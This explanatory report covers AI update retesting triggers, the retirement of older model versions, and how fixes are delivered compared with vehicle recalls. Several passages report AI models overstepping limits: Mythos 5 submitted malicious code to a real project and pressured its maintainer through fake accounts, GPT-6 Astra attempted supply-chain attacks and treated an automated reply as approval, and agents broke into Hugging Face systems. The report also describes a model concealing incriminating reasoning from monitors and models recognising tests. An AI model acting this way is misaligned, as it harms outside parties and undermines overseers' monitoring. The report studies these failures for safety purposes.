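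When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to complete a new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Some of the other examples can apply to an unaltered model. If researchers publish a much better way to draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens, the developer may have to reassess a version that has been in service for a year.

The Code also sets a time limit. A developer must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions:

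- The model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

A developer can use the third exception only if it foresees no materially different route to harm than with the reference model. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on short tests of relevant abilities. Finally, the developer must know of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk. This last condition matters because a model can refuse less often even if its abilities are unchanged.

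The Code gives no number for "materially", so two developers could make the same change and reach different conclusions. Abraham and Bucknall make the same criticism of current AI rules in general.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a threshold for when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's legal duties, which is a different question from when to repeat safety tests. The threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations (roughly six per weight for each token), about 17 million times fewer than the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on that scale can weaken a model's refusals. The threshold also misses changes to system prompts and routers, because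 it counts only computing power used for training.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires these larger developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. Each company therefore sets its own rule, though outsiders can compare its conduct with what it published.

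### Triggers that developers set for themselves

Anthropic's policy used to contain numerical triggers. Under the version in force when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more hardware. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment, even if each update was small. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it has relied more on its own judgement of whether a model is significantly more capable or riskier.

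OpenAI requires a review of a model and its safeguards when the model moves from one stage of use to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computer environments, practical work by employees, and release to customers. OpenAI says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This rule works well for new weights that are moving toward public release, but it is less clear how it applies to a system that has already reached the last stage. For example, a new system prompt in ChatGPT could change the product's behaviour without moving any model to a new stage.

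### What OpenAI retested in October 2026

OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, then updated Luna again on 29 October.

For the first update, OpenAI reported tests on harmful requests, including especially challenging ones, requests from users under 18 and requests with images. It also tested jailbreaks, some spread over several messages, and prompt injection. Other tests covered health advice, mental health conversations and factual errors. OpenAI also tested whether the models obeyed restrictions, respected warnings and avoided deceiving users. Together, these tests were much closer to a full evaluation than to a short regression test.

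The second update made Luna's replies shorter and less flattering for people on the free and Go plans or using ChatGPT without logging in. It also made the model less accurate. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that factual errors rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. Scores on the health tests fell too:

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
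|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (adjusted for length) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The 3.05-point fall in the mental health score is probably real. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new score. If the old score had a similar standard error, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points (0.97 × √2). The fall is 2.2 times that, which is more than chance would usually produce.

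OpenAI released the update with the same safeguards as the 7 October version. The new Luna made more factual errors than the version it replaced, but fewer than the one before that, the August model GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer that can compare each update with any older version could accept a long series of small declines. Its rule should state in advance which version is the baseline and how large a decline on each test would stop a release.

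OpenAI published the results for both updates on the day it announced them. It had been slower a year earlier. On 3 October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, but it did not publish its assessment, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), until 27 October, 24 days later. OpenAI said the update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

Results from a retest apply only to products that use the new version. OpenAI's 7 October update changed the models in ordinary chats but not those behind Codex or ChatGPT Work, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 with visuals, interactive features and faster responses*. In August, OpenAI had also updated only the chat models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls the new chat models the August versions and those still used in Codex and Work the July versions, which makes it easier to match test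 results to products.

### Triggers based on measured behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing words such as "material" with three triggers. They leave the exact thresholds open.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in ability, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation |
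| Drift | A large enough shift in replies to a broad set of prompts | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, search sources, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing power per answer | Disclosure in a log by a fixed deadline |

A developer can apply the component trigger without running a test, because it knows when it has edited a prompt. The capability and drift triggers depend on measurements, so someone must run a short test to find out whether a longer one is needed.

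The component trigger alone is too weak for serious changes because it requires only disclosure. If a developer switched off a biology classifier, logging the change would not stop anyone from getting dangerous help. A better rule would require a regression test after every component change and a full evaluation if that test found a significant difference.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a developer can also game a fixed test set. Once it knows which prompts can force an expensive re-evaluation, it can train the model to handle those prompts well while behaviour on others gets worse. This can happen without intent to cheat, because engineers tend to fix the failures they can see. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders private prompts. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

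*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed systems, recommends testing each update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set of prompts. Changing all the prompts would make it hard to compare versions.

They also define a simple measure of drift. The tester puts each reply into a category, such as "answered", "refused" or "passed to a human", and counts how often the category changes between two versions:

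D = prompts with a different outcome ÷ all prompts tested

D can show changes that cancel out in an average. Suppose a developer tests 2,000 prompts and the old version refuses 1,800. The new version answers 40 of those 1,800 but refuses 40 others that the old version answered. Both versions refuse 90% of the prompts, but D is 80 ÷ 2,000, or 4%. The 40 newly answered prompts might ask how to make a nerve agent, while the 40 newly refused ones might ask about safe doses of medicine. The refusal rate would stay the same despite both problems, but a reviewer could find them by reading all 80 pairs of replies.

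The direction of the changes also matters. If 60 prompts had moved from refusal to an answer and 20 the other way, D would still be 4%, but the refusal rate would have dropped to 88%. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt therefore gives strong evidence of a fairly small fall in the refusal rate.

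A high D does not by itself mean that an update has failed, since the update may correct bad replies. Some of the difference may also be random, and the developer can estimate how much by running the old version twice and calculating D between the two runs. Abbas and colleagues point out that D also does not detect a change in an answer's content if its category stays the same.

### Three failures in 2025

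On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it much more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Infobae reported that one Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI explained the failure in a post on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It began withdrawing it on 28 April.

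A rule that only required testing would not have helped, because OpenAI did test the update. Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger could have caught the change if the prompts had included users describing bad decisions. The simple measure D would probably have missed it, since both versions answered such users and only the content of the answers differed. The tester would have needed separate categories for answers that encouraged the decision and answers that questioned it. OpenAI could also have run further tests when the experts raised concerns, and it later said that it would let such concerns block a release.

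xAI's failures came from instructions given to the model. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks on changes and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

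On the night of 7 July, xAI changed software that supplied instructions to Grok's account on X. For about 16 hours, the instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. On 12 July, xAI blamed this software, not the underlying language model.

A component trigger covers both changes, which a rule based only on new weights would miss. In May, though, someone bypassed xAI's existing review process. It would have been safer if the servers had refused to load any prompt without a matching test record. Catching the July fault would also have required tests with conversations that already contained extremist messages. Grok was copying the tone of other people's posts, so ordinary questions might have produced acceptable replies.

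Anthropic's failures had no connection to a planned change in behaviour. In a report published on 17 September 2025, it described three overlapping infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse since early August:

- A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers.
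- A faulty server setting occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.
- A change to the software that selects each token exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code to run on a chip. The model sometimes lost its most likely next token as a result.

Anthropic's normal tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed faults. The faults affected different models on different hardware at different rates, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

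A component trigger would have flagged the routing change, but Abraham and Bucknall's list does not include compilers or server settings. Continuous drift tests on the live service would have had the best chance of catching all three faults, and Anthropic said it would start running quality tests there. Even these tests can miss a rare fault. With 0.8% of requests affected at random, 100 test prompts would have had only a 55% chance of reaching a faulty server (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), and the reply would also have had to be visibly wrong. Breaking down results by server type would reveal such a fault much sooner.

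### Certifying where an update changed behaviour

A developer usually wants an update to change some replies, so a low D across all prompts is not always the right goal. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, developed a way to check that an update changed behaviour only where the developer said it would. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer defines which requests the update should affect, such as medical questions. It publishes a hash of the definition so that it cannot alter the definition later.
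2. After training, the auditor sends the same sample of real requests to the old and new versions.
3. For requests outside the declared area, the auditor records how often the model's decision changes. Usama and Qadir call this share the leakage.
4. The auditor issues a certificate once the evidence shows, with a small chance of error, that leakage is below a set limit such as 5%.

The auditor does not need to know which answers are correct, because the method only compares the two versions. The auditor can also check the total after every request and stop once the evidence is sufficient, but this flexibility requires more data. With a 5% chance of error and no changes observed, the auditor would need 158 requests to certify leakage below 5%, compared with 59 for a single test of a size fixed in advance.

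A limit on overall change would reject some perfectly contained updates. The overall rate is:

share of requests inside the area × rate of change inside + share outside × leakage

In one update to a Qwen model, the declared area covered 8.9% of requests, and the model's decisions changed on 23.7% of those requests. Overall change would therefore be at least 2.1% (0.089 × 0.237) even with no leakage, so a 2% limit on D would fail the update for its intended changes alone.

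Usama and Qadir found that updates often leaked, changing decisions outside their declared area. They trained updates for models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and tested them mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. When they used LoRA fine-tuning to adapt some of the models to a subject or a new policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were in the declared area.

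Accuracy scores can miss how much an update changes a model's answers. After a medical update to a Qwen model, 9.9% of its answers to non-medical questions changed, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. Its accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, so the score alone would make the update look harmless.

Usama and Qadir reduced the leakage by also training each new model to repeat the old model's decisions on a set of unlabelled prompts. This cut leakage to between a third and a seventh of its previous level for the subject updates and some of the policy updates. Updates trained this way could qualify for a 5% certificate with a few hundred to a few thousand requests. The models kept large intended improvements, but one of the two main models lost part of a small gain in medical accuracy.

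The certificates do not yet work for open-ended chat, where none of the updates qualified for one. Grouping the requests differently on the server changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies, even though the model was unchanged. The method is therefore better suited to a model that approves refunds or sorts documents than to a general chatbot.

A certificate also does not establish that an update is safe. Changes inside the declared area could be harmful, and so could changes outside it that affect rare requests. If one request in 1,000 concerned weapons, an update could change every reply about weapons and add only about 0.1 percentage points to the leakage. To catch such changes, a developer would need a separate set of dangerous prompts with a much stricter limit.

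Regulators have begun to accept some changes that a company declares in advance, including changes to medical devices. Certificates could provide evidence that an update stayed within what the company declared.

### Models that learn during use

The triggers above work best when one version replaces another at a known time. A system that learns from its users may change after every conversation, so there is no obvious moment to retest it. If it learns separately for each user, there may be as many versions as users.

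Much of this learning can take place outside the weights. Abbas and colleagues recommend storing recent facts and user preferences in a separate memory, where the developer can correct or delete them without retraining the model. The developer would then change the weights less often, and run regression tests after each change. Stored memories can still affect safety. OpenAI found that users' saved memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. The developer should therefore test the system with realistic memories as well as with an empty memory, and repeat these tests after changing what the system may remember.

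If a model's weights keep changing, comparing each version only with the one before can miss a large shift. Twenty updates that each changed 0.5% of outcomes would all stay under a 1% limit on D, but together they could change up to 10%. The developer should measure D against the last version that went through a full evaluation, and repeat that evaluation when D exceeds a limit. The bounds in Usama and Qadir's certificates also add up, so four certificates of 5% each guarantee only that total leakage is below 20%.

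The EU's AI Act allows some high-risk systems to continue learning without a new assessment if the developer specified the changes in the original one. Specifying changes in advance is practical for a system that adjusts a few known settings, but much harder for a language model, because its developer cannot predict everything that users will teach it.

A developer can set clear points for testing by letting one copy of the model learn while customers use a fixed copy. At regular intervals, the developer saves a snapshot of the learning copy, tests it, and releases it if it passes. Customers get the improvements later, but every version they use has its own test results.

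## Handling older and newer versions in service together

Developers seldom withdraw a version as soon as it fails the current safety standard, because some customers have good reasons to keep using it.

### Why older versions stay in service

Business customers often keep an old version because they have already tested it. A company usually adjusts its prompts to suit one model and then checks the finished product. OpenAI advises customers switching models to run typical requests on both and compare the answers, speed and cost. Doctors may have to review those answers before a hospital can use the new model.

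Contracts and public commitments also keep old versions running. Anthropic gives each active model an earliest retirement date, usually about a year after release, and customers plan around it. Cloud hosts make separate commitments, which can last months longer.

Customers may also worry about the price of a replacement. In a Google forum thread, *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, one customer feared having to move to a model that cost many times more. Another user replied that Google offered a newer model in the same low-cost range.

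Cost is a reason for developers to retire models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

Some people like an old model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available, partly because it was "beloved by many users". Researchers also need old models to repeat earlier experiments and compare model generations.

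### Four choices for a version that falls short

A developer can keep the version and add safeguards around it, limit who can use it or what they can use it for, move its traffic to a newer version, or retire it.

Outer safeguards are protections around the model, such as classifiers, system prompts and monitoring. They are often the quickest remedy, and customers' software keeps working because the weights stay the same. One classifier can protect several old versions. But the developer has to test it with each version and get it installed everywhere those versions are offered, including on hosts that other companies run. It will also block some harmless requests.

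Limiting access makes sense when a version is acceptable for some customers or tasks but too risky for general use. In June 2024, OpenAI closed gpt-4-32k to new customers but let existing ones use it for almost another year. This was part of an ordinary retirement, but a developer could restrict a version that had failed a safety test in the same way. A developer can also vet customers. OpenAI requires an additional security review for wider access to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

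Under this approach, existing customers can still misuse a model, and limits on use are hard to enforce. If a clinic may use an old version to sort letters but not to advise patients, somebody has to check how the clinic uses it.

Moving traffic to a newer version changes the model's weights, so it can fix faults that a filter would miss. On 6 November 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview to the finished version of that model, according to Releasebot. Customers' software usually keeps running after such a move. Replacing a chatbot's model is riskier because its answers can change in many ways. If a customer has pinned a version, the change also breaks the promise that the model will stay the same and makes the customer's tests out of date.

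This option therefore suits aliases and chat apps best. Customers with pinned versions need a warning and time to test the replacement. The developer can also move 1% of the traffic first and compare the two versions' violation rates before moving the rest.

Retiring a version removes it entirely from a surface and frees computing capacity for newer models, but it also breaks any product that still depends on that version. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, the automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using those models would fail.

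A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly. Keeping the weights would let it run a new safety test on a retired version, which could be useful if a cloud host were still serving that version.

### Which faults outer safeguards can repair

Outer safeguards work best when the danger is easy to recognise from the request or the reply. A classifier can block a request for nerve-agent instructions even if the model behind it would have answered. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, showed how much such blocking can matter.

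Written instructions are less reliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

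The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with the model's cybersecurity classifiers off. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction helped a lot, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an attack on a real person. An instruction in the system prompt might work better, since that is where a model would normally find its limits.

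Monitoring can fail if the monitor accepts the model's own explanation. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. After a similar incident in its own tests, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

Harm that builds up over a long conversation is also hard to catch, because each message may look harmless. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. It may help the system detect that a user is becoming suicidal, but the model still has to respond well.

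Outer safeguards work poorly against bad judgement or false information. A filter that caught every wrong medicine dose, for example, would need more medical knowledge than the model has. A developer with such a filter would probably do better to use that knowledge to answer the question. The flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update was a similar problem because it affected ordinary replies that contained nothing forbidden.

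### Choosing which version to deal with first

A developer with several weak versions needs to know how much harm each one causes. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and has three versions. The violation rate is the share of requests that get a reply breaking the current safety policy.

| Version | Share of traffic | Violation rate | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 70% | 0.5% | 3,500 |
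| Middle | 25% | 2% | 5,000 |
| Oldest | 5% | 8% | 4,000 |
| Total | 100% | 1.25% | 12,500 |

The oldest version handles only 5% of requests but causes 32% of the violations (4,000 ÷ 12,500), a disparity the overall rate of 1.25% doesn't show.

The benefit of moving a version's traffic to the newest one is:

share of traffic × (old violation rate − new violation rate)

Moving the oldest version's traffic to the newest version would lower the overall violation rate by 5% × (8% − 0.5%), or 0.375 percentage points. Moving the middle version's traffic would lower it by 25% × (2% − 0.5%), also 0.375 points. Either move would prevent 3,750 violations a day, but moving the oldest version's traffic would disrupt only a fifth as many requests.

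A filter could do almost as well. If it caught 90% of the oldest version's violations, it would prevent 3,600 a day. If it also blocked 2% of harmless requests, about 920 of them would fail each day. That might be acceptable for a few months while customers test a replacement.

These calculations assume that people would ask the newest version the same things and that it would handle those requests as well as it handles its current traffic. Both assumptions may be false. Some people may have chosen the oldest version because it refuses less, and they would bring their dangerous requests to the newest one. The count also weights every violation equally. A rare reply that helps someone make a weapon could matter more than thousands of rude ones, so the developer should do a separate calculation for each type of harm.

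### Newer versions are not always safer

Moving traffic to a newer version helps only if that version is safer for the work it will do. There is good evidence that some safeguards have improved. In December 2025, AISI reported that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, up from minutes several model generations earlier. They still got round the safeguards of every system they tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

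A later AISI test of three OpenAI models gave a very different result. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested for attacks that put malicious code into software other people's systems use. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

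Nobody had asked the models to attack these projects. The researchers gave each model a difficult cybersecurity challenge with a list of permitted targets. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all unsuccessful, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, mainly by Claude Opus 5, which produced the responses to the models' commands. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with an AI model's help and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its result is less certain.

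The researchers switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers, which they think would have blocked much of this behaviour. The results therefore compare the models themselves and do not show how often customers would see such attacks.

GPT-6 Astra may also have realised that the setting was simulated. Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of its attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning. Differences in skill may also explain part of the gap. Many runs ended while a model was still trying to create a fake account, so a more capable model could get further without being more willing to attack.

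Clearer instructions greatly reduced the number of attacks. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it attacked in 4 of 49.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, while the older models never did. The only reply it received was an automatic message telling it to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but many customers run these models so that nobody has to watch them.

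In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based one test on lessons from July's Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into that company's systems during an evaluation. The models faced difficult or impossible tasks without production safeguards. Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

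Both sets of results could be correct. A model can learn to respect limits in one kind of task and still ignore them in another. Astra's training may have prepared it better for OpenAI's tests than for AISI's. In an update to the card six days after release, OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

According to the card, Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol, but it is also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details there. A monitor that reads this reasoning may therefore work less well on Astra, the newer model.

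Newer models can also do more damage if their safeguards fail. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders.

Results from another developer are more encouraging, though still uncertain. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 often did. But Opus 5.5 also mentioned more often that someone might be testing it, which may explain part of the improvement.

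A developer should therefore compare the old and new versions on the tasks it plans to move. GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks is probably the more relevant result for a customer-service bot with no tools. For a coding agent that can publish software, AISI's result is a strong reason to test the replacement with its production safeguards turned on before moving any traffic.

### How much notice customers get

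A developer that has promised notice before retiring a version can't retire it sooner without breaking that promise, so a version that fails a new safety test may stay in service until the notice period ends.

| Developer | Type of model | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image generators | At least 3 months |
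| OpenAI | Previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | At least 60 days |
| Google Cloud | Stable Gemini versions | Google announces the date after it releases the next stable version |

OpenAI can retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons, but promises to give as much notice as it reasonably can. Anthropic's deprecation page has no such exception, although the company would presumably act sooner in an emergency.

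OpenAI's notice periods vary. It gave GPT-5 six months' notice, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. On its deprecation page, OpenAI does not explain the shorter period or mention a safety problem.

Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. Its earlier terms promised at least six months, and in January 2025 it gave Claude 2 users 181 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 users got 61 days in autumn 2026. Shorter notice lets Anthropic remove an outdated model sooner, but it gives a hospital or bank much less time to test the replacement.

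Google Cloud closes a stable model to new customers one month before retiring it. This keeps more people from coming to rely on it while existing customers finish switching to another model.

Google can shut down preview models much faster. On 11 November 2025, it posted a notice listing two video models for shutdown the next day and two image models for shutdown three days later, though it may have warned customers earlier by other means. According to ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models, Google gave 11 days' notice for gemini-3-pro-preview in February 2026, although Google's documentation promised two weeks. ModelsLab has a commercial interest in criticising Google, and its account is the only evidence for the February case.

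### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, though customers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Many ChatGPT users protested, and some described losing a companion or a writing partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued in court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

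In late September, OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages in GPT-4o conversations to a newer model. This combined two of the four choices, since users kept GPT-4o for most purposes while another model handled the riskiest messages. Some users objected because they had chosen GPT-4o.

Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November. Four concerned deaths by suicide, and the other three came from people who said ChatGPT had caused serious psychological harm. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's release despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trained ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

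On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its main reason was that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people, and they had 15 days' notice.

The retirement dates depended on the surface:

| Surface | Retirement date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
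| API alias chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom versions of ChatGPT on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API snapshot from May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API snapshots from August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

The last GPT-4o API snapshots are due to shut down 11 months after most ChatGPT users lost access to the model. During that time, another company could still build a companion app on GPT-4o. The app's users would get protections like ChatGPT's, such as the switch to a newer model for sensitive messages, only if the company built them.

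## Delivering a fix: remote updates and physical recalls compared

A developer that has repaired a fault still has to get the repair to everyone who might encounter the fault. With a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, this can take minutes, because customers don't have to install anything. A car can also download new software if it has a connection and suitable hardware, but a mechanic has to fix a physical fault such as a cracked brake hose.

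| | Hosted model | Software in a physical product | Equipment repaired by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs the fix | Developer or host | The product, sometimes after its owner agrees | A mechanic or technician |
| Typical time to reach most copies | Minutes to days | Days to months | Months to years |
| What leaves copies unrepaired | Pinned versions and copies at other hosts | Products that are offline, too old or set to decline updates | Missing parts and owners who do not respond |
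| How the maker counts repairs | Server records | Reports sent by the product | Repair records from garages |

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) applies methods from cybersecurity to dangerous faults that appear after a model's release. It recommends that developers plan their response in advance, monitor the model, carry out the correction and then review what happened. It also recommends getting customers to accept beforehand that access may be restricted or withdrawn, because a contract dispute could otherwise delay an urgent fix.

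### How many recalled vehicles get repaired

In the United States, a vehicle recall is a legal process that doesn't always require taking the car to a garage. The manufacturer reports the defect to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes to owners within 60 days and offers a free remedy. It then files quarterly reports for two years, and annual reports for three more, on how many vehicles it has fixed.

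NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) uses this formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

By each recall's fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after the remedy became available, major manufacturers had remedied 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022. The yearly rate ranged from 52% for recalls in 2015 to 69% for those in 2022. These are the manufacturers' own counts, which NHTSA cannot verify.

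Newer vehicles have higher recall completion rates. For recalls between 2018 and 2022, the rate was 84.1% where the oldest vehicle was no more than three years old. NHTSA also gives 34.2% where the oldest vehicle was four to nine years old and 62.6% where it was ten or more, which contradicts its finding that the rate falls with age. These two labels are probably swapped, since the figures for individual model years do show a decline with age.

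Delay also seems to reduce the share of vehicles that get fixed. When owners heard within 60 days that a remedy was available, about 80% of vehicles got it, compared with roughly 50% when the wait was a year or more. The Takata airbag recalls involved both old cars and a shortage of parts. By the fifth quarter, Mercedes-Benz had fixed only 12.2% of its vehicles in those recalls, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls.

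### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part.

Tesla sent the remedy as a software update. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), the update had reached 1,821,966 cars, or 89.7%, by the end of March 2024. That share was 98.4% in the fifth quarterly report and 98.8% at the end of 2025, when 23,728 cars still lacked the update. Tesla had not subtracted any cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, so some of those 23,728 were probably no longer on the road.

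The gap between 98.4% and the 61% average shows how much easier it is to deliver a fix remotely, although the average includes many older cars. It does not show that the fix worked. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It listed 20 crashes and had concerns about three things:

- In NHTSA's tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, the warnings to the driver began no differently after the update than before it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).
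- Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it.
- Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems but had not included them in the recall.

If a manufacturer sends some safety changes as part of a recall and others as ordinary updates, the recall count no longer shows which cars have all the protections.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that NHTSA also asked Tesla, in an 18-page letter, how it had used the science of human behaviour in testing the remedy and which employees had done this work. The question was sensible because the defect concerned driver behaviour, and an update that installs correctly may still fail to keep a driver's attention.

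To judge whether the remedy worked, investigators would need to know not just that there were twenty crashes, but also how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot and how often similar crashes happened before the update. The inquiry is probably still open more than two and a half years after it began, since no closing decision appears to have been published by late 2026.

A regulator may not know which cars have received an update. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up a separate investigation into how Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system performs in poor visibility (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla had developed an update to help the system detect when its cameras' view was poor, but the agency still needed to find out which cars had received it and which were compatible with it.

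### Waymo's school-bus update

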